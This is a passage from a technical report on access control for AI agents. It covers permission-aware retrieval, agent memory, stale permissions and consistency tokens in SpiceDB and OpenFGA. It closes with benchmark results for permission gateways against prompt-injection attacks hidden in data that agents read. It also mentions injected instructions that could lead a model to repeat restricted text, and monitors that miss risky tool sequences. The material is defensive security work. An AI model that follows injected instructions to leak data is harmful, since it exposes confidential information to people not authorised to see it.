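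Caching becomes less effective if a stored answer depends on values from one request. If 1,000 checks for the same team contain different amounts, a cached "yes" for 180 dollars can't be reused for a call of 190. AuthZed says SpiceDB avoids this by leaving the request's values out of its cached results. It collects the conditions along the path and evaluates them at the end with the values from the current call. AuthZed argues that this adds little overhead compared with fetching relationships from the database, but gives no measurements.

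Conditions cause more problems for reverse queries, such as listing the orders that an agent may refund. That list now depends on the amount and the time. Without those values, OpenFGA's ListObjects fails, while SpiceDB returns the orders marked as conditional. Values that belong to each resource are even harder to supply. OpenFGA gives the example of a rule that allows access only to documents whose status is "draft". To list those documents, the caller would have to send the status of each one before knowing which documents are on the list. Storing the status in the tuples makes the list possible, but the application must then update the tuples whenever a document's status changes.

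### Is task-based access control a fourth model?

Some companies argue that agents need a new model instead of a combination of old ones. Cisco proposes task-based access control (TBAC), which authorizes a task, the tools it needs and the individual transactions within it. Cisco argues that roles, attributes and relationships designed for people don't fit agents because agents have no fixed job.

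Cisco's main example is an agent that orders a laptop for a new employee. If the agent impersonates the employee, it can't see the budget or use the purchasing tools. If it takes the finance manager's role, it can also read payroll data and confidential forecasts. This is a good argument against giving an agent a person's full permissions, but not against roles in general, because the company could create a role that only allows an agent to read the equipment budget and place orders.

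Traefik's *Understanding Task-Based Access Control* shows how one product implements the idea. A signed token lists the types of task an agent may perform, its tools and its limits, and a gateway compares each call with the token. In simplified form, the rule for an expense agent is:

```
"expense_approval" in token.authorized_tasks
  && call.tool in token.allowed_tools
  && call.amount <= token.max_amount
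```

Every line tests an attribute of the agent or the call, so the rule is ABAC. Traefik criticises ABAC because combinations of attributes become unmanageable, but its remedy is to keep each agent's values in that agent's token so that one rule works for all agents. The tests must also stay in one rule, because Traefik's gateway stops at the first rule that matches. If a company wrote each line as a separate rule that allows calls, the gateway would allow a call that passed the first test without checking the others.

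Traefik's example would not stop Bob, because the token identifies the expense agent but not the user, and "expense approval" only describes a type of work. The full version also compares the department in the token with a department that the language model writes in the call. An agent limited to sales could therefore submit an engineering expense by labelling it "sales". The company would still need to check the user and have a trusted record of which department each expense belongs to.

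Cisco describes TBAC as a layer on top of the existing models, not a replacement. Neither Cisco nor Traefik defines a new way to compute an access decision, so TBAC is better understood as a choice of what to authorize. That choice can matter a great deal, and products define "task" differently. In OpenFGA's schemas, a task is one piece of work with its own grants, and the application can record who started it. In Traefik's tokens, a task is a category of work that the agent may do for anyone.

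## How can retrieval be limited to documents the user may read?

Unlike a refund call, which contains an order number, a search call contains only a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the language model's input, which the model uses to write its answer. If Bob asks the support agent about planned redundancies and the search finds a confidential draft, the system must check whether he may read it before the text reaches the model.

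OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* tells developers to check permissions before any document reaches the model, because telling the model not to reveal the draft doesn't control access to it. The text would still be in the model's input, and a rephrased question or an injected instruction could get the model to repeat it.

AuthZed's *Building Agentic RAG with SpiceDB, LangChain & Weaviate* makes the permission check a fixed step between the search and the answer. The model can choose whether to search and what to search for, but it can't skip the check or change the result. If the check fails with an error, the sample code treats every document as denied. It also allows a document only when SpiceDB returns a definite permission, so a conditional result counts as a denial.

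The check also needs the right subject. OpenFGA's guide checks the user, while AuthZed's *Secure AI Agents with Fine Grained Authorization* limits retrieval to documents that the agent may read. Checking only the agent brings back the confused deputy problem if several users share it. A shared agent should retrieve only documents that both it and the current user may read.

There are four common ways to apply these permissions to a search, and each suits one of the three models better than the others.

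| Design | How it works | Model it suits |
|---|---|---|
| List, then search | Get the user's permitted documents and search only those | ReBAC, with a reverse query |
| Search, then check | Search everything and discard what the user may not read | ReBAC, with a batch of checks |
| Labels in the index | Store permissions beside each passage and filter on them during the search | ABAC |
| Partitioned index | Build separate indexes for different roles | RBAC |

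### Listing the permitted documents first

In OpenFGA's example, Beth can view the engineering folder and all three documents in it, while Carl can view only the roadmap. When Carl asks a question, the application calls ListObjects, which returns `document:roadmap`. The application then passes that identifier to the search as a filter, so the other two documents can't appear in the results.

This works well for Carl because his list is short. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* recommends this design when a user can read roughly 1,000 documents and they are a small share of the total. AuthZed's *Protecting a List Endpoint* suggests its own reverse query, LookupResources, when a user can read fewer than 10,000. If each user may read 2% of a collection, these limits correspond to collections of 50,000 and 500,000 documents.

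ListObjects limits both its running time and the number of results, so it can return only part of a longer list without raising an error. The agent might then report that the company has no policy on damaged goods when the policy is simply missing from the list. OpenFGA's streaming version of ListObjects has no limit on the number of results, but the time limit still applies. Rules that contain `and` or `but not` take longer to evaluate, so they use up more of that time.

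### Searching first and checking each result

The application can instead search the whole collection and then check which results the user may read. If the search for Carl finds all three engineering documents, the application sends three permission checks in one batch, keeps the roadmap and discards the rest. The application doesn't need a list of everything Carl can read, but he may get fewer results than he asked for.

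The number of candidates the search must return depends on the share of them that the user may read. Suppose that share is 2% and that a document's readability is independent of its relevance to the question. To get ten readable results, the search needs on average:

```
candidates = results wanted / share readable
           = 10 / 0.02
           = 500
```

Even 500 candidates contain at least ten readable ones only about 54% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 780.

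OpenFGA suggests fetching two to three times as many candidates as needed. That is enough for someone who may read a third to a half of the collection, but not for someone who may read only 2% of it. For the second person, thirty candidates would include 0.6 readable documents on average, and 55% of searches would return nothing.

The permission checks are manageable. OpenFGA's SDKs send up to 50 checks per request by default, so 500 candidates take ten requests, which can run in parallel. An index usually stores several passages from each document, and one check covers them all.

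AuthZed fetches a page of candidates, checks them, and repeats until it has a full page of permitted results, so it doesn't have to choose the number of candidates in advance. With 20 candidates per page and 2% readable, ten results would take about 25 rounds. The application also needs a stopping rule, because some users have fewer than ten readable documents. A search by meaning could stop when the remaining candidates are no longer close to the question.

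The search engine has to do extra work too. RAG systems commonly turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the vectors closest to that of the question. To save time, the index compares the question with only some of the vectors, so it can miss a close match. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, describe the additional work with an inflation factor:

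```
λ = passages in the index / passages in the index that the role may read
```

They round λ up to a whole number. At 2%, λ is 50, so a search for ten results becomes a search for 500. The search's queue of candidates also becomes 50 times as long, for example from 100 entries to 5,000.

Measurements from a real database agree with this formula. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) tested PostgreSQL's row-level security, which removed forbidden rows after the vector search. In a test based on an organisational hierarchy, users could read 3.6% of the collection on average. For 100 results, the formula gives 100 / 0.036, or about 2,800 candidates. The search actually needed a queue of more than 3,000 to keep finding the right results.

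### When relevance and permission are related

In an ordinary company, permission and relevance are often correlated. Alice will probably ask about her own customers, whose records she may read. If she can read half of the documents relevant to her question, retrieving 20 candidates gives her ten readable results on average, even though she can read only 2% of the collection.

The documents closest to a query can also be ones the user isn't allowed to read. If Bob asks about executive pay, the 500 closest documents may all belong to human resources, and he isn't allowed to read any of them. Fetching more candidates would eventually find a document he can read, but that document might have little to do with executive pay.

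Passages from one document share its permissions, so if a search returns 50 passages from a single long report, the user may read either all of them or none. Even if the readable share averages 2%, it therefore varies more from question to question than the independent calculation predicts. A company should measure this share on real questions rather than rely on the readable share of the whole collection.

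Zhong and colleagues used randomly chosen passages as questions and paired them with randomly chosen users. By default, Han and colleagues instead drew each question from passages that the role could read, which is closer to Alice's case than to Bob's.

### Storing permission labels in the index

A search can also filter on labels stored with each passage. A label might list the groups that may read the document, and an attribute rule would then require the user to belong to one of them. Labels can also contain the document's region or classification.

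Like other stored attributes, labels add work when permissions change, and the amount of work grows with the number of passages. If a company gives another team access to a folder of 2,000 documents with ten passages each, it has to update 20,000 labels.

The application can automate those updates by following the permission system's stream of changes. OpenFGA describes a local index built this way:

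1. The application reads each change to the relationship tuples.
2. It works out which users gained or lost access to which documents.
3. It stores the result where the search can use it.
4. After a search, it checks each result with OpenFGA again, in case someone has lost access since the last update.

OpenFGA recommends this design when users can read many documents but only a small share of the collection, as in Google Drive. The last step prevents an outdated label from exposing a document, but it can't restore one that the label has hidden. If Alice gained access to a document a minute ago, the search may skip it, and the last step then never checks it.

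Two vendors do part of this work for their customers. AuthZed's Materialize, which is in early access, sends an event whenever a user gains or loses a permission. Auth0 FGA, Auth0's managed service, similarly streams insertions and deletions to a table that the customer keeps next to its own data. Auth0 warns customers to protect this table as sensitive data and to keep personal information out of its identifiers.

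The application can instead filter by folder, which takes less work. It lists the folders that a user can view, searches within them, and then checks each result. In OpenFGA's example, however, Carl has access to the roadmap but not to its folder, so this filter would hide the one document he can read. The application would have to add documents shared with him directly.

None of these filters helps if someone can read the index without going through the application. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication. It also cites a 2023 finding that most of a passage's text can be reconstructed from its vector. Anyone who can copy the vectors can therefore read much of the collection, even if the original text is stored elsewhere.

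### Partitioning the index by role

If each role has its own index, a search covers only documents that role may read, but every index needs its own copy of the shared documents. Suppose ten departments each have 8,000 private passages and share a handbook of 20,000. A single index would hold 100,000 passages, while ten department indexes would hold 28,000 each, or 280,000 in total.

Storing the handbook in its own index brings the total back to 100,000, and each question then needs two searches. This is easy with one shared handbook, but a real company may have hundreds of combinations of roles. With an index for each combination, every question would need many small searches.

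HoneyBee, built by Zhong and colleagues, is a compromise between one shared index and one index per role. It starts with a single index and repeatedly splits the largest one. Each time, it moves the role that saves the most search time per unit of extra memory, until it reaches a memory limit. When a user asks a question, the system looks up a small set of indexes that together contain everything the user may read. It searches those, removes any forbidden passages and merges the results. The filter matters because most of the indexes still serve several roles.

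Zhong and colleagues compared HoneyBee with row-level security on a single index, using a million rows of Wikipedia text, 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. Each search returned ten results, and both systems had to reach a recall of 0.95, meaning they found on average 95% of the results an exhaustive search would.

| Simulated permissions | Average share a user may read | HoneyBee compared with row-level security | Memory for one index per role |
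|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational hierarchy | 3.6% | 6 times faster with 1.4 times the memory | 3.5 times |
| Random | 5.4% | 1.3 times faster with 1.9 times the memory | 3.8 times |
| Layered roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8% | More than twice as fast with 3 times the memory | 7 times |
| Layered roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5% | Little to gain, even with one index per role | 7 times |

Partitioning helps most when each user can read only a small share of the documents and permissions follow the structure of the organisation. If permissions are random, the system can cleanly separate few groups of documents. When users can read more than a quarter of the collection, filtering after the search already works well.

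The advantage also grows with the number of results. For 100 results under the hierarchy, HoneyBee was about 13.5 times faster than row-level security and used 1.24 times the memory. For users with up to three layered roles, building an index for every combination of roles took 134 times the memory of a single index and was only slightly faster than one index per role.

Two newer methods by Han and colleagues, Veda and EffVeda, group passages that exactly the same roles may read, then copy or merge these groups within a storage limit. Each search begins with the indexes that contain only passages the user may read. If these supply ten close matches, the system briefly probes the mixed indexes, which also contain passages the user may not read, and searches one of them more deeply only if it might contain a closer match.

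In Han and colleagues' tests, Veda answered questions 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee, and EffVeda was 8.5 to 32.6 times faster. On a set of a million vectors, EffVeda also cut the time needed to divide the data from 77–1,339 seconds to 2–4 seconds. The tests covered three data sets and several storage limits, with one role per question. These are the developers' own comparisons, and the permissions were again synthetic. The tests also drew every question from readable passages, which may favour a method that searches readable indexes first. For users who can read much of the collection, Han and colleagues recommend a single index with filtering.

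Partitioning alone may not be enough for a shared agent, which needs the documents that *both* it and the user may read. Partitioning suits RBAC because a user may read everything that *any* of their roles may read, so the system can search several indexes and combine the results. But an index built for Alice's role may contain documents that the agent may not read, and the system must still filter those out. Partitions also depend on stable roles. HoneyBee can add a user to an existing role by updating its lookup table, but a grant that lasts for one task would rarely justify a new index.

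Yalamarthi and Pappachan argue that vector databases don't yet fully support fine-grained policies because correct enforcement, high recall and fast answers are hard to achieve together. A company can combine the designs by using roles or labels to remove most forbidden documents with little computation, then checking the remaining candidates against the relationship graph. An outdated label could then hide a document the user may read, but it couldn't expose a forbidden one as long as the graph is correct.

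### Copied permissions

The permissions in the graph may be out of date. When documents come from Google Drive or SharePoint, the company copies their text into the index and their permissions into OpenFGA. If Alice then stops sharing a file with Bob in Google Drive, OpenFGA will still allow him access until the next synchronisation. Checking each result again doesn't help, because the check uses the same outdated permissions. For especially sensitive files, the application could check permissions in the original service before using the text, though this would slow the answer.

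The copied text can become outdated even when the permissions are current. If someone deletes a confidential paragraph from a file that Bob may read, the paragraph stays in the index until the company processes the file again. In the meantime, Bob can still receive the deleted paragraph, although every permission check is correct.

### Following links between documents

Some retrieval systems store facts as a graph and follow links from the first result to related material. If the system checks permissions only on the first result, a user who may read a project page could also receive a linked budget that they may not read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system named Retrieval Pivot that checks authorization at every step through the graph. An agent that follows links by making further searches needs the same check on each search.

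### What a denial reveals

An answer can disclose that a document exists without quoting it. In AuthZed's example, Bob from sales asks about engineering standards, and the agent replies that the information is restricted to the engineering department. This helps an honest user request access. But if Bob asked about a secret merger with a named company, a similar reply would suggest that documents about the merger exist.

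AuthZed's guide to list endpoints recommends returning an empty result both when there is no data and when there is nothing the user may see. Following this advice also means not giving an agent the number of denied documents, since it could mention the number in its answer. But AuthZed's agent example passes this count to the model when the model decides whether to search again. A company could tell users when they are denied access to ordinary documents, but return an empty result for collections whose existence is confidential.

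### Cached answers

To save time and money, an application may cache an answer and reuse it when someone asks the same question. Suppose Alice asks why a customer left, and the agent answers from a confidential account review. If the application matches questions only by their wording, Bob can ask the same question and receive Alice's answer even if he isn't allowed to read the review, because the application skips the search and its permission check.

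Storing answers separately for each user prevents this, but users then can't share any of them. It also doesn't stop Alice from receiving the answer after she has lost access to the review. A more precise method is to save the identifiers of the documents behind each answer and check the user's permissions for them before reusing it. If an answer drew on six documents, Bob must have permission to read all six.

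A bug in cache software can also expose one user's data to another. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some people saw titles from other users' chat histories. OpenAI's report, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, traced the problem to a bug in the library that connected its servers to a cache. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the next request on that connection could receive the cancelled request's data. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI fixed the bug and added checks that data from the cache belongs to the user requesting it. The incident didn't involve document retrieval, but a cache of retrieved answers needs the same check.

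### Agent memory

An agent's memory is harder to control because it may contain notes in the agent's own words. While helping Alice, a support agent might save the note "account 12 is likely to cancel in March". If it uses one memory for all users, it could repeat this to Bob, even if his document searches return only documents he may read.

Separate memories for each user would keep the note from Bob but would not account for a change in Alice's own access. If she leaves the north team, the agent can still tell her what it learned from the account's files. To prevent that, each note needs a record of its sources, and the application has to check the user's access to them whenever it loads the note, as it would for a search result. The software that writes the memory should add this record, not the language model, which might leave a source out.

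### Summaries of several documents

A summary can reveal something from every document it draws on, so the safest default is to show it only to people who may read all of them. Suppose 40 people may read a sales forecast and 25 may read a staffing plan, but only 12 may read both. A summary of the two is safe to show only to those 12, although 53 people may read at least one of the documents.

Agents can easily break this rule by saving the summary as a new document. If Alice's agent saves it in a folder that 200 people can open, the summary gets the folder's permissions, and the next search will show it to any of them. Posting the summary in a shared channel causes the same problem, because the retrieval checks covered only Alice and not the channel's other members. Before letting the agent save or post the summary, the enforcement point would have to compare the new audience with the readers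 of each source.

That rule can be too strict, because a summary may contain only a harmless total or may use a confidential document merely to confirm a public date. Someone with authority over the sources could then approve a wider audience, but the language model that wrote the summary should not.

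## How out of date can a permission be when an agent acts on it?

An authorization service often checks permissions against data that is a few seconds old, because reading the newest data every time would be slower. It can therefore allow a call that relies on a permission Alice has just withdrawn. An agent can make many more calls in those seconds than a person browsing a website could.

### The new enemy problem

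Old permission data does the most harm when someone loses access and new confidential material appears soon afterwards. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem and give two examples. In the folder example, the service applies two changes in the wrong order:

1. Alice removes Bob from a folder.
2. She asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its permissions.
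3. The service takes account of the move but not the removal, so Bob can read the new documents.

In the document example, the service applies an old permission to new content:

1. Alice removes Bob from a document.
2. She asks Charlie to add new text to it.
3. The service checks Bob against the permissions from before the removal, so he can read the new text.

Replacing Charlie with an agent makes both failures more likely. Charlie might take several minutes to move the documents, and by then the removal has probably reached every copy of the data. An agent could move them a second or two after Alice asks. The service also can't use Alice's request to Charlie to determine the order of events, because she may make it in a chat or by phone.

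### Ordered timestamps and consistency tokens

Zanzibar keeps its data in Spanner, a Google database that gives each change a timestamp. If one change could have led to another, the earlier change always gets the lower timestamp. Zanzibar evaluates each check on a snapshot, which contains every change up to a chosen time and none after it.

Suppose that in the folder example Alice removes Bob at time 10 and Charlie moves the documents at time 20.

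| Time of the snapshot | Is Bob on the folder's list? | Are the new documents in the folder? | Can Bob read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 15 | No | No | No |
| 25 | No | Yes | No |

Bob is denied at every time because no snapshot contains the move without the removal.

Snapshots alone don't solve the document example, because the text is in the application's own storage and not in Zanzibar. If Alice removes Bob at time 10 and Charlie saves the new text at time 20, the application could show Bob the new text after a check on the snapshot from time 5. Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which it calls a zookie:

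1. When Charlie saves the text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may change the document. Zanzibar evaluates this check on the latest data and returns a token that encodes the time, here 20.
2. The application stores the token and the new text in a single write.
3. When Bob opens the document, the application sends the token with the check. Zanzibar has to use a snapshot from time 20 or later. Any such snapshot includes the removal at time 10, so the answer is *denied*.

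The token sets the earliest snapshot Zanzibar may use, so Zanzibar can use any later one, including one it already has nearby. If the application sends no token, Zanzibar chooses a recent snapshot that it can probably read without contacting a distant data centre. The folder example is still safe in that case because the changes are still in order, but the document example is not, because the snapshot may be older than Bob's removal.

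### Why a service accepts old data

Checking permissions against the latest data would require data centres around the world to coordinate on every check. Pang and colleagues rejected this for Zanzibar because it would add long round trips and make the service less available. Most applications using Zanzibar could tolerate moderately old data.

Their figures, from a week in December 2018, show how a token's age affects latency. The database's copies exchanged replication heartbeats every eight seconds, so a check with a token more than ten seconds old could usually use a copy in the same region, while a newer token often required a trip to another region. Checks with older tokens were about 100 times as common, and their latency peaked at about 3 milliseconds at the 50th percentile, 11 at the 95th, 20 at the 99th and 93 at the 99.9th. Checks with newer tokens were significantly slower.

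Zanzibar also rounded the time of each snapshot up to a coarse unit, such as one or ten seconds, so many checks used the same snapshot and could share cached results. When one server passed a check to another, the receiving server found the answer in its cache only 10% of the time. Pang and colleagues still considered the cache essential because it prevented bursts of identical requests from overloading the database.

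### SpiceDB's consistency levels

SpiceDB lets the caller choose how fresh the data must be for each check. AuthZed's *Consistency* describes four levels:

| Level | Data that SpiceDB uses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `minimize_latency` (default for checks) | A recent snapshot that is likely to be in the cache | May miss a recent revocation |
| `at_least_as_fresh` | Data at least as recent as a given ZedToken, SpiceDB's consistency token | The application has to store and send tokens |
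| `at_exact_snapshot` | The data at the time of the token | Gets older with every second, and fails once SpiceDB has deleted that snapshot |
| `fully_consistent` | The latest data when the call starts | Bypasses the cache |

At the default level, SpiceDB rounds the time down to a multiple of five seconds, so the data can be up to five seconds old. Moshenko (2023), in *Hotspot Caching in Google Zanzibar and SpiceDB*, explains that the service can keep using the previous snapshot for a while to avoid abandoning its whole cache at once. According to AuthZed's *Commands*, this extra period defaults to a tenth of the interval, or half a second. With the database CockroachDB, SpiceDB by default also subtracts 4.8 seconds so that it can read from nearby copies. If all three delays add up, a check could use data that is 10.3 seconds old.

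A consistency token avoids this delay for the refund. When Alice withdraws her grant, the application deletes the tuple and SpiceDB returns a ZedToken. The application stores the token with task 9, and the enforcement point sends it with every later check for that task. None of those checks can use data from before the withdrawal.

Deciding where to store the token is harder when a change affects a permission indirectly. If Alice leaves the north team, task 9 and order 447 don't change, so a token stored with either would stay the same. AuthZed advises applications with hierarchies to refer to the parent resource. A company could also keep one token for its latest revocation of any kind and send it with every check. This covers all revocations, but each new one makes some cached results unusable.

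A check at the `fully_consistent` level needs no token, but on CockroachDB it could miss a revocation made a moment earlier. AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency* lists this level as a guaranteed way to see a change that was just made. AuthZed's *Datastores* says that the guarantee does not hold on CockroachDB, where the clocks of two database servers can differ by up to 500 milliseconds by default. AuthZed recommends a ZedToken where the guarantee matters.

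CockroachDB doesn't order unrelated changes the way Spanner does. SpiceDB's default setting makes all writes overlap to preserve their order, which limits how many writes it can handle. A setting named `insecure` removes that limit but may bring back the new enemy problem.

### OpenFGA's cache

OpenFGA has a simpler design. According to *Query Consistency Modes*, its caches are off by default, so every query has strong consistency. But OpenFGA recommends turning on the cache for checks in production, which makes responses faster but staler. A company that follows this advice has to choose a mode for each check. `MINIMIZE_LATENCY`, the default, uses the cache when possible, while `HIGHER_CONSISTENCY` reads from the database.

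According to OpenFGA, cached items last ten seconds by default in version 1.19.0. The limit applies to each item separately, so an answer may depend on older data. For example, if the server computes an answer from a list of tuples it cached nine seconds ago, then caches that answer for another ten, the underlying data could be 19 seconds old by the time the answer expires.

OpenFGA doesn't yet have a consistency token, although its developers are considering one. This affects both the folder and document examples. Zanzibar and SpiceDB include the snapshot's time in the key of each cached result, so one answer never mixes data from different times. The cache keys OpenFGA describes represent only the query, so a check could combine an old list of the folder's readers, which still includes Bob, with a new link from a document to that folder.

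To limit the use of slower checks, OpenFGA suggests storing the time at which a document's permissions last changed. If they changed within the cache's lifetime, the application should bypass the cache. The sample code in OpenFGA's guide appears to have the two branches reversed, so that it uses the cache after a recent change and bypasses it otherwise. A developer who copied it would run slow checks unnecessarily and still miss revocations. Even the corrected version would miss Alice's departure from the team, because that doesn't change the time stored with the order.

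A cache controller, which is off by default, looks for recent writes and discards the cached items they may affect. Permission checks trigger it at most once every ten seconds unless the company shortens the interval.

### How many calls can follow a revocation?

The greatest number of calls that can use a revoked permission is:

```
calls = calls per second × seconds of delay × number of agents
```

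An agent that makes 20 calls a second can make up to 100 calls during a five-second delay. Ten such agents working in parallel under the same permission can make 1,000.

| Source of the outdated permission | Longest delay | Calls by one agent | Calls by ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiceDB's default interval | 5 seconds | 100 | 1,000 |
| One cached item in OpenFGA | 10 seconds | 200 | 2,000 |
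| SpiceDB on CockroachDB, with all default delays | 10.3 seconds | 206 | 2,060 |
| A login token with 15 minutes left | 900 seconds | 18,000 | 180,000 |
| A login token with an hour left | 3,600 seconds | 72,000 | 720,000 |

These are upper limits. If Alice's withdrawal falls at a random point in a five-second interval, the delay averages about 2.5 seconds, or 50 calls. Most single agents are also much slower than 20 calls a second, because the language model has to read each result before it writes the next call. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured an average of 1.70 seconds between successive calls in one test. At that speed, an agent makes about three calls in five seconds. Reaching 20 calls a second would take about 34 such agents, or one agent that issues many calls at once.

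The harm also depends on the other limits in the policy. If the ledger shows 640 dollars of refunds under Alice's task today, the agent can pay out at most 360 dollars more, however many calls use the old grant. Reading customer records has no such limit, so 100 calls could expose the records of 100 customers. A limit of two calls a second at the enforcement point would reduce that to ten.

### Old data, late actions and old plans

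A perfectly fresh check doesn't ensure that the permission still holds when the refund happens. Suppose Alice withdraws her grant at 14:30:00. The refund could still go through for any of these reasons:

- **Stale data.** The agent calls the refund tool at 14:30:03, and the service checks a snapshot from 14:29:58. The answer was already wrong when the service gave it.
- **A gap between check and use.** The service correctly allows the call at 14:29:59, but the payment system doesn't carry it out until 14:30:10. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.
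- **An old plan.** The agent decided on the refund at 14:20. If the enforcement point checks the actual call, it notices the withdrawal. If it checked only the plan, it does not.

A consistency token solves only the problem of stale data. Even SpiceDB's `fully_consistent` level ignores changes that arrive after the call to SpiceDB has started.

Old plans can also cause harm when no permission has changed. Suppose the agent reads at 14:20 that a parcel is lost and decides to refund the customer, but the parcel arrives at 14:25. All six refund conditions still hold at 14:30, because none of them depends on the parcel's status. The company can prevent this refund only by making that status a condition, or by having the agent check it again before issuing the refund.

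What a withdrawal can still prevent therefore depends on how far the refund has progressed. Zhou and Zhang distinguish several stages, which look like this for the refund:

| State of the refund when Alice withdraws | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| The agent has not made the call | Deny it, if the check uses current data |
| The call is waiting in the company's queue | Stop it, if the queue checks the grant again |
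| The payment system has accepted the request | Ask the payment system to cancel it |
| The request timed out with an unknown outcome | Block a retry, then find out whether the original went through |
| The customer has the money | Recover it by other means |

Revoking Alice's access to a file stops future reads but can't recall text that the agent has already sent to someone.

### Studies of agents that act on old information

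Lilienthal and Hong studied gaps between an agent's tool calls, such as reading a payee's details from a file and then sending the money. If someone edits the file in between, the agent acts on outdated information. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and kept the 66 that suited their study. They labelled 56 of these as having such a gap.

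They tested three defences with the language model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tools, but detected only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned.
- Combining two tools into one operation reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

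With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%. The starting share is oddly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only the gaps that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. In that case, the true share would be much higher both with and without the defences.

The shorter gap is the most useful result, but combining tools achieves it by not having the model read the first result before the second call. That works for a payment whose details software can copy directly, but not for one where the model has to judge whether the bill looks genuine. The study tested one model from 2024, with no actual attacks or revoked permissions, so it shows how long an agent's gaps last but not how often an agent uses a permission it has lost.

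Browser agents have a similar problem, because a page can change between an agent's decision to click and the click itself. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a later study that found this gap to be common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites. The survey lists only these two papers on the subject, so there is little evidence about how often such gaps cause harm.

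### Roles and attributes in login tokens

Caches usually expire within seconds, but any roles or teams listed in a login token stay the same until the token expires, which may take minutes or hours.

Role changes can take effect late when a product copies roles into a token and relies on the copy. Core RBAC doesn't require this delay, because it checks role membership on every request. Attribute rules and contextual tuples have the same problem when they take Alice's teams from a token. A refund check could use a fresh ZedToken and still depend on a team that Alice left an hour ago, because the ZedToken only controls the age of stored tuples.

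How out of date a permission can be depends more on where each fact behind it comes from than on the choice of access control model. The problem is worse with long-running agents, since an agent may keep working with a token after the user has gone home.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay. An agent making 20 calls a second could make at most 6,000 calls after a revocation if its token lasts five minutes, compared with 72,000 if it lasts an hour. With five-minute tokens, the agent would need 12 new ones an hour, and would have to stop within five minutes if the login service failed. A system can also cancel tokens before they expire. Zhou and Zhang report that when a user revokes an authorization, MiniScope invalidates the session tokens that depend on it. The cancellation then has to reach the component that accepts the token, which brings back some of the lookups that tokens were meant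 to avoid.

An expiry condition on a tuple helps here because the grant ends without an update. If Alice's grant runs until 15:00, a check at 15:01 fails even on a snapshot from 14:59, as long as the enforcement point sends the correct time.

### What fresher answers cost

Speed comparisons between engines offer limited guidance. Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar, found in their 2024 paper that it was much faster than both OpenFGA and Rego, the policy language of Open Policy Agent. For part of the comparison, they used their own translations of OpenFGA's models. Cedar also doesn't look up Alice's teams itself, so a company that must fetch them before each decision has to add that time. Ibrahim and Li's more recent tests of OpenFGA with agents did not include Cedar or Rego.

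For most agents, the language model takes far longer than the permission check. If a fresh check takes 50 milliseconds and the enforcement point makes the refund's four checks one after another, they add 200 milliseconds, or about 12% of the 1.70 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured between calls. If the checks run in parallel, they add about 3%. This delay matters less for a refund agent than for a web page that has to load at once. But a document search with 500 candidates needs 500 checks, which put a heavy load on the database if they bypass the cache.

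AuthZed argues that higher consistency is necessary only in some cases, such as when someone who has just lost access tries to delete a document. It makes more sense to choose between a fresh check and a cached one by how much harm one wrong answer could do than by whether the agent is reading or changing data. An administrator may be able to restore a deleted document from a backup, but no one can recall a payroll file that an agent has read and sent to the wrong person.

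The remedies also behave differently when a component fails.

| Remedy | Effect on speed | What happens during a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Send the token from the latest revocation | Small, since the service can still use any cached data that is new enough | If no reachable copy is recent enough, the call has to wait or fail |
| Bypass the cache | Slower checks and more load on the database | No call can proceed without the database |
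| Check again when a queued call is about to run | One more check for each queued call | Queued calls wait until the decision service returns |
| Use short-lived login tokens | Frequent renewals | Agents stop when their tokens expire |

Fresh checks are more vulnerable to failures because they may depend on one particular copy of the data. When Pang and colleagues measured Zanzibar's availability, they allowed 5 seconds for a check with an older token but 15 seconds for one with a newer token, because the database could take up to 10 seconds to choose a new leading copy after a failure. An enforcement point that waits only 2 seconds would deny refunds during that time. It should not use cached answers for refunds instead, because it would be accepting old permissions when it can't receive new revocations.

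For refunds, the company can close most of the remaining gap by also closing the task's account in the ledger when the grant is withdrawn. Every later attempt to reserve money then fails, even if the authorization service still has an old copy of the grant. For this to work, the enforcement point has to reserve the money immediately before sending the refund to the payment system. Refunds that already have a reservation can still go through, so the application should wait for those to finish or fail before telling Alice that the withdrawal is complete.

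## What do permission checks prevent in tests, and what do they leave open?

A permission check is useful only if it stops harmful calls and still lets the agent finish its work. A test has to measure both, because a gateway that denied every call would stop every attack.

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks each call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, a form of ABAC. Kodathala's gateway combines roles with rules about arguments. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) start with fixed scopes and data limits, then add a short-lived certificate that records what the user asked for. In all three cases, the developers tested their own system. Two of the three tests used AgentDojo, whose tasks include attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. ASB is another benchmark of attacks on agents.

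| Test | Attacks without the check | Attacks with the check | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Progent* on AgentDojo | 39.9% succeeded | 1.0% succeeded | About as many tasks completed as before |
| *Progent* on ASB | 70.3% succeeded | 3.9% succeeded | About as many tasks completed as before |
| Kodathala, eight attack scenarios | Up to 62% reached the tool, depending on the language model | None reached the tool | No legitimate tasks in the test |
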